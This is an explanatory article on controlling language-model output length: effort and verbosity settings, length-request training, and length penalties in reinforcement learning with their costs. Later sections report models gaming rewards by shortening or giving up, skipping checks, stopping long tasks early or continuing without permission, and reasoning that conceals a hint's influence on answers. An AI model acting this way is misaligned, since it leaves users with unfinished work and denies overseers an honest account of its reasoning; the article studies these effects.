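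Lowering effort doesn't necessarily shorten replies. Anthropic says that effort barely changes the length of replies on Claude Fable 5.2, and that users should ask for shorter ones in the prompt. Someone who lowers effort to stop answers from rambling may get answers that are just as long, with less reasoning behind them. At low effort, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 is also more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, when its instructions are long.

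OpenAI has one setting, effort, that guides the amount of reasoning and another, *verbosity*, that guides the amount of detail in the answer. Verbosity can be low, medium or high. Unlike a token cap, it "influences detail level but not hard limits", according to OpenAI's help page. A customer can therefore ask for thorough reasoning and a brief answer, and set a high cap in case something goes wrong.

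OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 recommends using the verbosity setting for the usual level of detail and the prompt for what a particular task needs. It also suggests telling the model what to keep in a short answer (such as the conclusion, the evidence for it and any important caveat) and what to cut first (introductions and repetition). A cap can't set these priorities because it just cuts off the end of any answer that exceeds it.

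The same setting can have different effects on different models. Anthropic reports that medium effort on Claude Sonnet 5 is comparable to high effort on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and advises customers to test the levels again when they change models. Prompt instructions can also go out of date. GPT-5.6 is more concise than GPT-5.5 by default, so OpenAI warns that an old instruction to "be concise" can now make answers too brief.

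### Length requests and the training behind them

A cap works on any model because the software enforces it. A length request or a countdown only adds text to the model's input, and Anthropic's effort setting also changes the prompt. Such text affects the length of an answer only if the model has learned to connect it with shorter or longer outputs.

Song, Lee and Ko (2025) found in *Hansel* that requesting a length has little effect without that training. They trained Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, to summarise news articles, then compared the lengths of its summaries with those of human-written ones. When the training prompts didn't mention length, the average error was 14.8 words. Adding the target length to the prompt after training didn't reduce the error, which was 15.2 words. When the training prompts had also stated the length of each summary, the error fell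 to 1.6 words.

Their own method reduced the error to 0.4 words by training the model to write hidden markers every 20 words that count down to the end. In a fifth of the training examples, one more word followed the final marker, so that the model would learn to finish its sentence instead of stopping abruptly. An AI judge rated the quality of the summaries as highly as that of summaries written without length control. At a target of 130 words, much longer than a typical summary in the data, the average error was 1.0 word with the markers and 7.4 words when the target was given only in the prompt. These averages exclude summaries that never ended.

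General-purpose models also vary in how well they follow length requests. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) added a word limit to 802 prompts from AlpacaEval. The limit for each prompt was the length of the shortest answer from three leading models. Stating the limit reduced the share of GPT-4 Turbo's answers that exceeded it from 77% to 49%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much weaker model, the share fell from 89% to 7%, so following a limit doesn't depend on general ability alone.

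The researchers then taught models to obey limits by changing the preference data. Suppose the preferred answer to a prompt has 300 words and the rejected one has 150. Adding a limit of 200 words to the prompt makes the shorter answer the preferred one. They also made a copy of each pair with a limit that both answers met, and kept the original preference. After ordinary DPO, a Llama-2 model with 70 billion parameters broke 65.8% of the limits. With the new pairs added, it broke 7.1%, and the rate stayed below 10% even when the researchers cut the limits to a tenth.

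When the prompt had no limit, this model's answers averaged 220 words, compared with 211 after ordinary DPO, so it had learned to follow limits without becoming briefer in general. At its stronger setting, R-DPO (the version of DPO with a length term) produced shorter answers even without a limit, averaging 187 words, but still broke 45% of the limits it was given. All the requests in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* used the same wording to set a maximum length, so the experiment doesn't show how the trained models would handle other wordings or a minimum length.

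Exact lengths are harder to hit. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the average error was 66% for Claude Opus 4.6, 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 135% for GPT-5.4, all since replaced by newer versions. An answer can't fall short of its target by more than 100%, so GPT-5.4's average must include some answers that were far too long. Very short targets exaggerate such errors, since a 96-token answer to a request for 32 tokens counts as a 200% error. The test also set lengths in tokens, while people usually ask for words. Steering with the Length Value Model cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's error from 71% to 44%, and adding eight rounds of drafting and revision cut it to 6%. However, the method picks whichever plausible token best fits the remaining length, even if another is more probable, and the test didn't measure the quality of the answers.

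## How does a length penalty in training work, and what does it cost in accuracy?

A length penalty lowers the reward as a response grows, so training makes shorter responses more likely even when nobody asks for them. Models trained this way have lost anywhere from none to a third of their correct answers. The loss depends largely on whether the penalty also applies to wrong answers and on how the training algorithm rescales the rewards. Some penalised models became more accurate, partly because the same training taught them to solve more problems.

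### When a shorter answer earns more

The simplest penalty is a fixed charge per token on correct answers:

$$R = c\,(1 - \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the length in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token. If correct and wrong answers are about equally long, the average reward is the accuracy times $(1 - \gamma\bar{\ell})$, where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length.

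Suppose a model can reason for 2,000 tokens and be right 80% of the time, or for 1,000 tokens and be right 72% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.0001$, the long version earns 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.640 and the short one 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.648, so training favours the short one. With $\gamma = 0.00005$, the long version wins by 0.720 to 0.684. The two are equal at

$$\gamma = \frac{0.80 - 0.72}{0.80 \times 2000 - 0.72 \times 1000} \approx 0.000091$$

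Above that value, the model gets a higher reward by using fewer tokens, even though its accuracy drops by 8 points. The training is still working as designed, because the saved tokens raise the reward by more than the lost correct answers lower it.

A per-token penalty that suits one problem can be far too high for another. If a harder problem needs ten times as many tokens, with the same two accuracies, the break-even penalty is a tenth as large. At $\gamma = 0.00005$, a correct answer of 20,000 tokens would get zero reward, the same as a wrong one. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mismatch between difficulty and penalty. Most alternatives try to avoid it.

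### Other ways to charge for length

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare each correct answer with the other correct answers to the same prompt:

$$R = c\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \mu}{s}\right)\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths, and $\sigma$ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An answer of average length pays $\alpha/2$, whether the average is 300 tokens or 10,000. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it earns 0.90, while an answer one standard deviation shorter earns 0.95 and one that much longer earns 0.85. Since $\alpha$ is below 1, every correct answer earns more than a wrong one. But the charge has no target length. When all the answers get shorter, the average falls with them, and the shortest still earn the most.

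Arora and Zanette prove that this penalty costs no accuracy in an idealised case where the model can learn a correct response to every prompt. The choice between 80% and 72% doesn't arise in that case, so we can't conclude much from the proof about models that can't solve everything.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open reinforcement learning system, charges only for responses near a fixed limit. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus

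$$P(\ell) = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell \le L_{\max} - L_s \\ \dfrac{L_{\max} - L_s - \ell}{L_s} & L_{\max} - L_s < \ell \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & \ell > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the limit and $L_s$ the length of the ramp before it. In a run that *ReSPO* (2026) describes, the limit was 8,192 tokens and the ramp covered the last 4,096. A correct answer of 4,000 tokens therefore earned 1, one of 6,144 tokens earned 0.5, and one at the limit earned 0. Wrong answers paid as well, but a correct answer at the limit still earned more than a short wrong one.

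DAPO's length penalty increases gradually once a response passes a threshold. This avoids the noise of giving every cut-off response a bad score, which can punish sound reasoning just for running over. The penalty mainly guards against very long responses, since those below the threshold aren't penalized. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) defines the penalty relative to a budget, so the same formula can be used for tasks with different limits. *DARTS* (2026) used DAPO's settings and found that a larger penalty lowered performance on its tests by 2% to 7%.

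*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) returns to the plain cut-off. During training, a response that exceeds 4,000 tokens earns zero, and a correct one within the limit earns the full reward. The cut-off also reduces the computation needed for training, because generation stops at the limit. In a second version, the limit drops to 2,000 tokens for questions the model already solves at least about half the time.

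All these methods treat a response as a single block. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, try to charge only for the parts that contribute little. They split the reasoning into steps of roughly equal length and check how much each step raises the log probability that the model gives to the known correct answer. Call this gain $g_k$. If a correct response is longer than the median correct response, $\ell^*$, its total penalty is

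$$P = \lambda\,\frac{\ell - \ell^*}{\ell^*}$$

and step $k$ pays a share proportional to $e^{-g_k/\tau}$. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\tau$ sets how unevenly the steps share it. With $\tau = 0.5$, a step that adds nothing pays 2.7 times as much as one with a gain of 0.5. Such large gains are rare, making up about 4% of steps. One weakness is that a step can rule out a tempting mistake without making the right answer any more probable at that point, and this method would charge it as filler.

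*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) uses a length term that can reward either longer or shorter responses, depending on the question. For each question, the method sorts the sampled responses by length and compares the accuracy of the longer half with that of the shorter half. The term rewards length if the longer half is more accurate, rewards brevity if the shorter half is, and is zero if they are equally accurate.

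### Why wrong answers usually pay nothing

Charging every answer seems natural, since a wrong answer costs as much to generate as a correct one. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, report what happened when they did this with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that they had already trained on school mathematics. They used GRPO with the reward

$$R = c - 0.005\,\ell$$

After 50 steps of training, the average response on GSM8K had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy also fell on the other three tests.

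The average reward per question is the model's accuracy minus its average length penalty. Before training, this was 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147. After training, it was 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, so the reward rose even though accuracy fell by a third. If the same penalty had applied only to correct answers, shortening the responses would have lowered the reward from about 0.328 to 0.304.

The problem is worse on hard questions. On GSM-Hard, a version of the test with larger numbers, the model started with 15.3% accuracy and an average of 97.3 tokens. The same formula gives this a reward of −0.33, so the model would have scored higher by giving up at once. If the length penalty applies only to correct answers, giving up scores zero, and any chance of a correct answer raises the expected reward as long as the penalty is smaller than the reward for being correct.

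A length penalty that applies to wrong answers causes a further problem in GRPO. If all the responses to a prompt are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so even a tiny difference produces large advantages. In a group of two wrong answers, the shorter gets an advantage of 1 and the longer −1, whether they differ by one token or a thousand, and however small the penalty is.

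In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse of several training runs to this mechanism. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a bonus for short correct answers, and all three runs that added a length term for wrong answers collapsed. Even with a weight of 0.01 on the added term, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 88.8% to 65.8% and average length fell from 5,553 tokens to 901.

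This evidence is weaker than it looks. One of the two runs without the added term also collapsed, ending at 59.6% accuracy with 591 tokens, while the other reached 84.4% with 2,255. The formula Lee and colleagues give for the added term penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, but their explanation requires the opposite. They also say the advantages can grow without limit, but with 16 responses GRPO's formula can't produce one larger than about 3.9. The arithmetic of the Llama run is a better reason to exempt wrong answers from the length penalty.

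### What the penalties saved and what they cost

Most of the results below come from small reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on the outputs of its larger model, R1. "Before" means before training with the length penalty.

| Penalty | Model and test | Tokens before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative charge, α = 0.1 | DeepSeek 7B, MATH500 | 4,000 → 2,800 | about 1 point lower |
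| Relative charge, α = 0.2 | DeepSeek 7B, AIME 2024 | 14,000 → 9,000 | about 2 points lower |
| Zero reward past 4,000 tokens | DeepSeek 1.5B, five maths tests | 10,499 → 2,466 | 51.7% → 56.7% |
| Zero reward past 4,000 tokens | DeepSeek 7B, five maths tests | 7,747 → 2,405 | 68.0% → 69.7% |
| Stepwise | DeepSeek 1.5B, five maths tests | 9,775 → 3,486 | 47.7% → 53.4% |
| Stepwise | DeepSeek 7B, five maths tests | 8,283 → 4,072 | 64.2% → 66.8% |
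| Charge on all answers | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 78 → 29 | 53.9% → 35.6% |

Arora and Zanette got their results with only 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The penalty shortened responses to easy problems far more than responses to hard ones. Compared with the same training without a penalty, $\alpha = 0.2$ cut token use by 77% on GSM8K and 22% on AIME. The original 7B model used more than a page to answer "How much is 1+1?", while a penalised version used a few tokens. At $\alpha = 0.4$, responses shrank quickly, but accuracy fell more.

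They also tried teaching brevity without a penalty, either by fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct answers or by using DPO with its shortest correct answers preferred to its longest. Both methods did worse than simply cutting off the original model's output.

The penalised training also rewarded correct answers, so the gains in the table don't show that brevity made the models better at mathematics. A fair comparison needs a model that had the same training without the penalty, which Peng and colleagues provide. Reinforcement learning without the penalty raised the DeepSeek 1.5B model's average accuracy on four tests from 65.0% to 68.1%. With a linear length penalty, the model ended at 64.6%, which is only 0.4 points below its starting accuracy but 3.5 points below its accuracy after training without the penalty.

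Results on the hardest problems also vary between evaluations. Liu, Dong and colleagues found in their own tests that the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed at about 55% after training with the cut-off. When Li, Lou and colleagues tested the same released model, it scored 49.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 52.4% for the original model, and 35.6% on AIME 2025, compared with 39.4%. It did slightly better than the original on two easier tests.

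A tight limit can lower accuracy outside mathematics too. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes models that can reason before making a decision, with a penalty that starts once the reasoning exceeds a budget. A budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning but lowered accuracy on a test of paired decisions from 61.7% with no penalty to 52.9%. The developers chose a budget of 3,072 tokens instead.

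### Is the penalty or the training algorithm to blame?

Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that the accuracy losses in earlier work came from poor optimisation, not from crude penalties. They identify three problems with using GRPO and a length cut-off together. Cutting off many responses makes the rewards noisier, which distorts the advantages. Clipping removes updates to rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Early in training, all 16 responses earned zero for nearly half of the prompts, so the model could learn only from questions it already found easy.

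The recipe addresses each of these problems. It divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group, lets rare words gain more probability before clipping applies, and discards prompts whose responses all earn zero or all earn the full reward. The first change alone raised accuracy on AIME by about 3 points at the same length. With the full recipe, responses first got much shorter, then grew again to use more of the 4,000 tokens.

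Peng and colleagues blame the reward itself, because it combines correctness and length in one number. With the linear charge, and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a correct answer's advantage is

$$A = (1-p) - \gamma\,(\ell - p\,\bar{\ell})$$

where $p$ is the share of the group's answers that are correct and $\bar{\ell}$ is their average length. They object that the formula compares each answer with $p\,\bar{\ell}$, not with $\bar{\ell}$. If a quarter of the answers are correct, with an average of 4,000 tokens, the standard is only 1,000, so nearly every correct answer looks too long.

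The encouragement given to two correct answers still differs by $\gamma$ times the gap in their lengths, whatever the standard is, but the encouragement for being correct at all shrinks. For a correct answer of average length, the formula reduces to $(1-p)(1-\gamma\bar{\ell})$. With $\gamma = 0.0001$, this is 0.45 in the example instead of 0.75.

The method calculates the advantages for correctness and length separately. The length advantage compares correct answers only with one another, so it sums to zero across them and doesn't change their total advantage for being correct. It also shrinks when few of the answers are correct. The DeepSeek 1.5B model trained this way scored 68.5% with an average of 4,908 tokens, compared with 68.1% and 6,061 tokens when trained without a penalty.

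Separating the two parts doesn't remove the trade-off. Suppose a model gives an even mix of the 2,000-token and 1,000-token answers from the first example. If short correct answers gain 5.3% of the correctness reward and long correct ones lose as much, training again favours the short answers, which are right only 72% of the time.

The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. Peng and colleagues compared their method with a linear charge under GRPO, which divides by each group's standard deviation, while their own method doesn't. Arora and Zanette had already warned against that division. If all the answers to a prompt are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, GRPO gives the shortest answer an advantage of

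$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

and $\alpha$ drops out. Reducing the penalty therefore doesn't reduce the pressure. In the earlier GRPO example, an answer got the same advantage for being one of only two correct ones out of eight. When Arora and Zanette tried the division, length and accuracy both fell sharply.

This would affect easy problems most, because every answer to them is correct, and the results are consistent with that. With the linear penalty, the DeepSeek 1.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.2% to 76.1% as its answers shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421. Its accuracy rose slightly on AIME 2025, the hardest test. A penalty that was simply too high for hard problems and too low for easy ones should have produced the opposite pattern.

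Li, Lou and colleagues saw something similar when they trained with the relative length penalty for 800 steps. With $\alpha = 0.2$, accuracy on MATH500 was 60.5%, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO, while accuracy on the harder AIME 2024 was nearly the same.

Three of the methods that largely kept accuracy (the relative charge in its original form, the cut-off with its new recipe, and the separate advantages) don't divide by each group's standard deviation. Much of the avoidable loss therefore seems to come from how the algorithm rescales a combined reward. Even with better optimisation, though, a penalty can still reduce accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that with their recipe, different penalties only moved the model along one curve of accuracy against length. When they applied the recipe to a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, with a limit of 6,000 tokens, its accuracy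 on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%.

The paper attributes that loss to the public training problems, which may be too easy for such a model. Adding only the largest quarter of the changes to the original model, at 70% strength, restored accuracy to 66.7%. The merged model still used 46% fewer tokens than the original across five tests.

### Why accuracy can peak at a middle length

Removing the penalty doesn't always give the most accurate model. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with several kinds and strengths of length control, keeping the rest of the training the same. In many cases, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 using about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% using over 12,000 when trained without a penalty. They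 found the same pattern in one model's answers to programming problems.

To find out why, the researchers sampled many answers to each problem. The most common answer was right more often as reasoning got longer, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising. But the answers also became more scattered, so a single sample was less likely to match the most common one.

Suppose a model gives its most common answer to a problem 80% of the time, and that answer is right on 60% of problems. A second model reasons for longer, and its most common answer is right on 70% of problems, but it gives that answer only 65% of the time. If we count a sample as correct only when it matches a correct most common answer, single samples would be right 48% of the time for the first model and about 46% for the second. The longer reasoning would therefore be more accurate for someone who samples many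 answers and takes a vote, but slightly less accurate for someone who asks once.

The peak doesn't appear in every model. Qwen3-1.7B did as well without a penalty as with the best one, or slightly better. The best penalty strength also differed between models and methods, so developers have to search for it.

One of the penalties charged wrong answers as well:

$$R = c - \beta\,\ell\,\max(a, 1/G)$$

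where $a$ is the model's accuracy on that prompt, $G$ is the number of sampled responses and $\beta$ sets the strength. This didn't generally ruin the training, which suggests that a charge on wrong answers can be safe if it is small where the model rarely succeeds.

### Penalties when no answer is simply correct

A story or a piece of advice gets a graded score from a reward model and has no single correct answer, so correctness can't determine which responses receive a length penalty. Subtracting the penalty from the score lets a model make up for poor quality by writing less. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that suggests search queries, points out that short reasoning may mean that the user's intent was obvious or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input. If training rewards an exact length instead, the model can reach it by repeating itself.

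*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports similar trouble when training with a judge that saw the final answers but not the reasoning. Rewarding the shortest reasoning reduced its length to zero. A two-sided ramp cut the reasoning by 60% but lowered the AIME score by more than 25 points. The developers settled on a one-sided penalty, which doesn't pull the model towards a particular length.

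The modified reward with which Li, Lou and colleagues kept Qwen3-8B's chat answers from growing, called GR3, multiplies instead of subtracting:

$$R' = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is now the average length of all the responses to the prompt. With $\alpha = 0.33$, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one half as long keeps 86%. Halving the length is therefore worth about 0.095 to a response with a score of 0.9 but only 0.02 to one with a score of 0.2. A worthless response gains nothing from being short. The method needs scores that are never negative, since otherwise a longer bad response would lose less.

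GR3 also works with verifiable rewards. On AIME 2024, the DeepSeek 7B model scored 60.1% using 7,923 tokens after training with GR3, compared with 57.1% using 11,079 tokens after ordinary GRPO.

But with graded scores, GR3 can still cause training to discourage the better response. Suppose one response scores 0.80 and has 1,200 tokens, and another scores 0.75 and has 800 tokens. GR3 adjusts their scores to 0.573 and 0.593, which ranks the better response lower. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied GR3 to stored responses and found that 11.7% of the advantages changed sign, compared with 0.3% when they first reduced the scores to pass or fail.

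Their own method, QGLAS, calculates the advantages from quality alone and then adds a bonus:

$$A_i' = A_i + \lambda h_i$$

The term $h_i$ is positive only if a response has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average of such responses. Otherwise it is zero. The term cannot change the sign of an advantage, and it does not directly penalize a good response for being long. Length matters most when the good responses have similar scores, because the weight $\lambda$ is larger then.

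Weng and colleagues compared the methods on instruction following, difficult chat prompts and creative writing, adjusting the strength of each method so that output lengths were similar. The table shows the average score and number of tokens, including any reasoning tokens.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5, 3,792 tokens | 43.0, 6,571 tokens |
| Quality reward only | 32.0, 4,207 tokens | 60.3, 7,199 tokens |
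| GR3 | 29.2, 2,824 tokens | 55.1, 4,780 tokens |
| QGLAS | 32.3, 2,845 tokens | 60.0, 4,904 tokens |

QGLAS kept nearly all of the average gain while using about a third fewer tokens. Despite the average gain, GLM-4.7-Flash's instruction-following score fell from 53.0 to 40.1 with the quality reward alone and to 39.0 with QGLAS. Much of the gain came from creative writing, which a GPT-4.1 judge scored.

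QGLAS also depends heavily on the reward model. If the reward model overrates a padded response enough to give it a positive advantage, QGLAS will never make that advantage negative. Some of the sign changes under GR3 may have corrected such errors, but comparing them with the reward model's own scores can't show which ones did.

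## What else changes when a model is trained to be brief?

Training a model to be brief can make it leave out words that help the reader, or steps that help it get the task right. Experiments have found both effects in small models. It is less clear whether shorter reasoning also reveals less about why the model chose its answer, because researchers have measured this in different ways and some of their results conflict.

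### Fewer tokens can mean more work for the reader

A length penalty lowers the reward for each token a model writes, regardless of how easy the text is to read. "The book the professor wrote" has one token fewer than "the book that the professor wrote", so it gets a slightly higher reward, even if readers take longer to understand it.

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for dense writing in nine frontier and near-frontier models: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. They collected ten casual conversations, five coding sessions and 70 essays on school topics from each model, and counted constructions that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty. The table gives an example of each construction, with a plainer wording.

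| Construction | Example | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | the book the professor wrote | the book that the professor wrote |
| Noun used as a verb | calendar it | put it in your calendar |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | this asymmetry bites | this asymmetry causes a problem |
| Three or more nouns in a row | horror movie soundtrack generator | a program that writes music for horror films |
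| Related words far apart | had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims | had claims for water, mold or structural damage |
| Rare word combinations | reader-patience budget | how long a reader will stay patient |

All nine models used inanimate subjects with such verbs more often than human writers did, and they also used rare word combinations more often. Most also put related words further apart, and in conversation they used more noun stacks and more relative clauses without "that".

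The comparison with people is limited, however. For inanimate subjects and rare word combinations, it relies on the essays alone, and American school students wrote the human essays. Skilled adult writers might also use rarer word combinations than students.

In a second comparison, Clark and colleagues paraphrased each sentence by translating it into Japanese and back with a translation model, which kept the meaning roughly the same but changed the wording. If a construction was rarer in the paraphrases, the language model could have expressed the same content without it. Rare word combinations, nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that" were all rarer in the paraphrases for nearly every one of the nine models. Relative clauses with "that" were more common, which suggests that the models tend to leave out "that" when it is optional.

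Machine translation favours common wording, so it would probably make any text plainer. But text from two small Llama models and the base version of Olmo 3 changed much less, so translation can't explain the whole difference. Within the Olmo family, the changes were smallest for the base model, larger for the chat model and largest for the reasoning model. Training after pretraining therefore seems to contribute to the style, although this training affects much more than length.

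Clark and colleagues didn't test whether people found these texts harder to read. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, looked for signs of difficulty in more than 84,000 real conversations about money and health by counting how often users repeated a request or asked for clarification. Neither the length of the answers nor their readability was consistently related to these signs. When answers were short, users repeated fewer requests if the vocabulary was more varied, but this link weakened as answers got longer.

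These are correlations, and people repeat requests for other reasons too. Still, they don't support the idea that a shorter answer is always easier to follow. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Friedman and colleagues in which people checked explanations that contained faulty reasoning and found the errors most accurately when the explanations were of medium length.

### Can a length penalty cause dense writing?

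Clark and colleagues suspect that training for correct answers, together with limits on how much text a model can process, favours dense language. To test whether pressure on length could have this effect, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to turn structured descriptions of events into single English sentences. The reward was

$$R = c\,f - \lambda\,\ell$$

where $c$ is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly, $f$ is 1 if it has the right format, $\ell$ is its length in tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token.

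Most of the training events had two correct wordings that differed by one token, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". People are more likely to include "that" when the next words are hard to predict.

The formula for the effect of RLHF also applies here. If a short sentence $s$ and a long sentence $l$ are both correct and differ by $\Delta$ tokens, full training multiplies the original odds of the short one by a fixed factor:

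$$\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(l)} = e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}$$

where $\beta$ is the KL weight. With $\beta = 0.04$ and a difference of one token, $\lambda = 0.03$ multiplies the odds of the short version by about 2.1, and $\lambda = 0.1$ multiplies them by about 12. Without a KL penalty, the model has no optimum short of always choosing the short version, so the shift depends on how long training lasts.

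Clark and colleagues ran 24 training runs, varying the length penalty and using the KL penalty in only some of them. Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model leave out "that" over 98% of the time in both constructions where it had practised the choice. Runs with neither penalty showed no consistent preference, ending with anywhere from 0% to 100% short versions. With the KL penalty, the preference for short versions grew more gradually as the length penalty increased.

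The model also became more likely to leave out "that" after "sure" and "so", although the training hadn't covered those wordings. Of four unrelated choices that the researchers tested, only the preference for "the old house's roof" over "the roof of the old house" changed, and only without the KL penalty.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write densely. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't study frontier models during training, so the experiment doesn't establish that such penalties explain those models' style. It also didn't train the model on stacking four nouns or using a noun as a verb, which are much larger changes than leaving out "that".

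Rewarding correct answers doesn't by itself explain dense writing, because responses often grow longer when the reward has no length term. An explanation must also include some pressure to save tokens, such as a length penalty or a tight limit. The study has no evidence about how much of this pressure each frontier model received.

Models can become more capable without writing more densely. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult constructions, and in eight of those the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. The study can't show which change in training was responsible.

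### Shortcuts and unfinished work

A length penalty can also affect how a model approaches a task. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's relative penalty, which applies only to correct answers. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up during training, though they checked only one answer per problem. The researchers then looked for side effects on other tasks.

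One task was to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained a single error, "independant". Before training, the model got this right in 94% of attempts by checking the text word by word. After 100 steps with a penalty of $\alpha = 0.4$, it got 84% right. In half of the wrong attempts, it had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no mistakes. It chose this method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed how it approached the task as well as when it stopped.

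The researchers made about 100 attempts with each model, so the drop of 10 points is about 2.3 standard deviations, which is suggestive but not conclusive. They also compared the trained model with the original, not with one that had the same training without the penalty, so other effects of the training may have contributed. When they told the trained model to think step by step, it went back to checking every word, so it hadn't lost the ability.

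A version with further training at $\alpha = 0.6$ also had to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. On two problems, it made the requested change but often stopped before copying the remaining functions, which didn't need editing. A user who replaced the old file with this output would lose working code. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later function did need a change, performance recovered fully.

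Much of the model's behaviour stayed the same. On 100 everyday chat prompts, an AI judge's ratings showed little difference between versions trained with and without the length penalty in confident false claims, confusion, hostile tone, or giving too much or too little information. On 2,500 requests related to fraud and deception, the version trained with the penalty refused curtly more often and explained its refusals less often, but its overall refusal rate changed only slightly.

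Length penalties might also teach AI agents to abandon long tasks too early, though this is a conjecture. Some users of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reported that the models stopped before meeting the user's explicit conditions for finishing, and gave poor reasons for stopping. Suppose training rewards success with one point and subtracts one millionth of a point for each token. Another 50,000 tokens of work then lower the reward by 0.05, so they increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. A user with an important task might gladly pay for a smaller improvement.

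No experiment has tested this explanation for the early stopping, and there are several others. A model might learn to finish before it reaches a length limit, or training might check only part of each task and so reward unfinished work. Other users saw the same models carry on without permission, so a general tendency to stop early can't describe all their behaviour.

### Does shorter reasoning still show what determined the answer?

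A chain of thought is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness matters to people who read the reasoning to check a model's work. Researchers can't compare the text directly with a full account of the model's internal computation, so they look for evidence in the model's behaviour.

One common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If the model chooses C with the hint but not without it, the hint probably influenced the choice. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

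Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", and found that these words appeared less often with their length penalty. The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B instead used an AI judge, which counted reasoning as faithful only if the text gave the hint as a reason for the answer. By this measure, faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty in Qwen3-4B, in an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and in Arora and Zanette's own models.

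When the Qwen3-4B researchers applied the keyword search to those models, they closely reproduced Arora and Zanette's figures for all but one. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how faithfulness is defined. For example, a model can write that the professor favours C but that it should work out the answer itself, and then choose C anyway. The keyword search counts this as faithful because the hint appears in the text, while the judge counts it as unfaithful.

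Suppose the hint changed 100 answers. Before training, 60 mention the hint and 20 of those give it as a reason. After training, 45 mention it and 30 of those give it as a reason. The keyword measure therefore falls while the stricter measure rises. Both results are correct, but the stricter measure is closer to the definition of faithfulness, because a reader needs to know that the hint affected the answer, not just that the model mentioned it.

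Among Qwen3-4B's responses of similar length, those from the penalised version were still more faithful, so the increase didn't come only from producing more short responses. The change in length could account for at most about 41% of the increase under the strongest penalty, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for the rest. The faithfulness rate also depended heavily on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt, so testing a single setup isn't enough to answer the question.

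### Predicting answers and detecting influence

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, used a different test. If the reasoning is faithful, it should help an observer predict how the model will answer a related question. For example, an observer might read why a model predicted that one patient had diabetes, then guess its prediction for a similar patient. The faithfulness score is

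$$F = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

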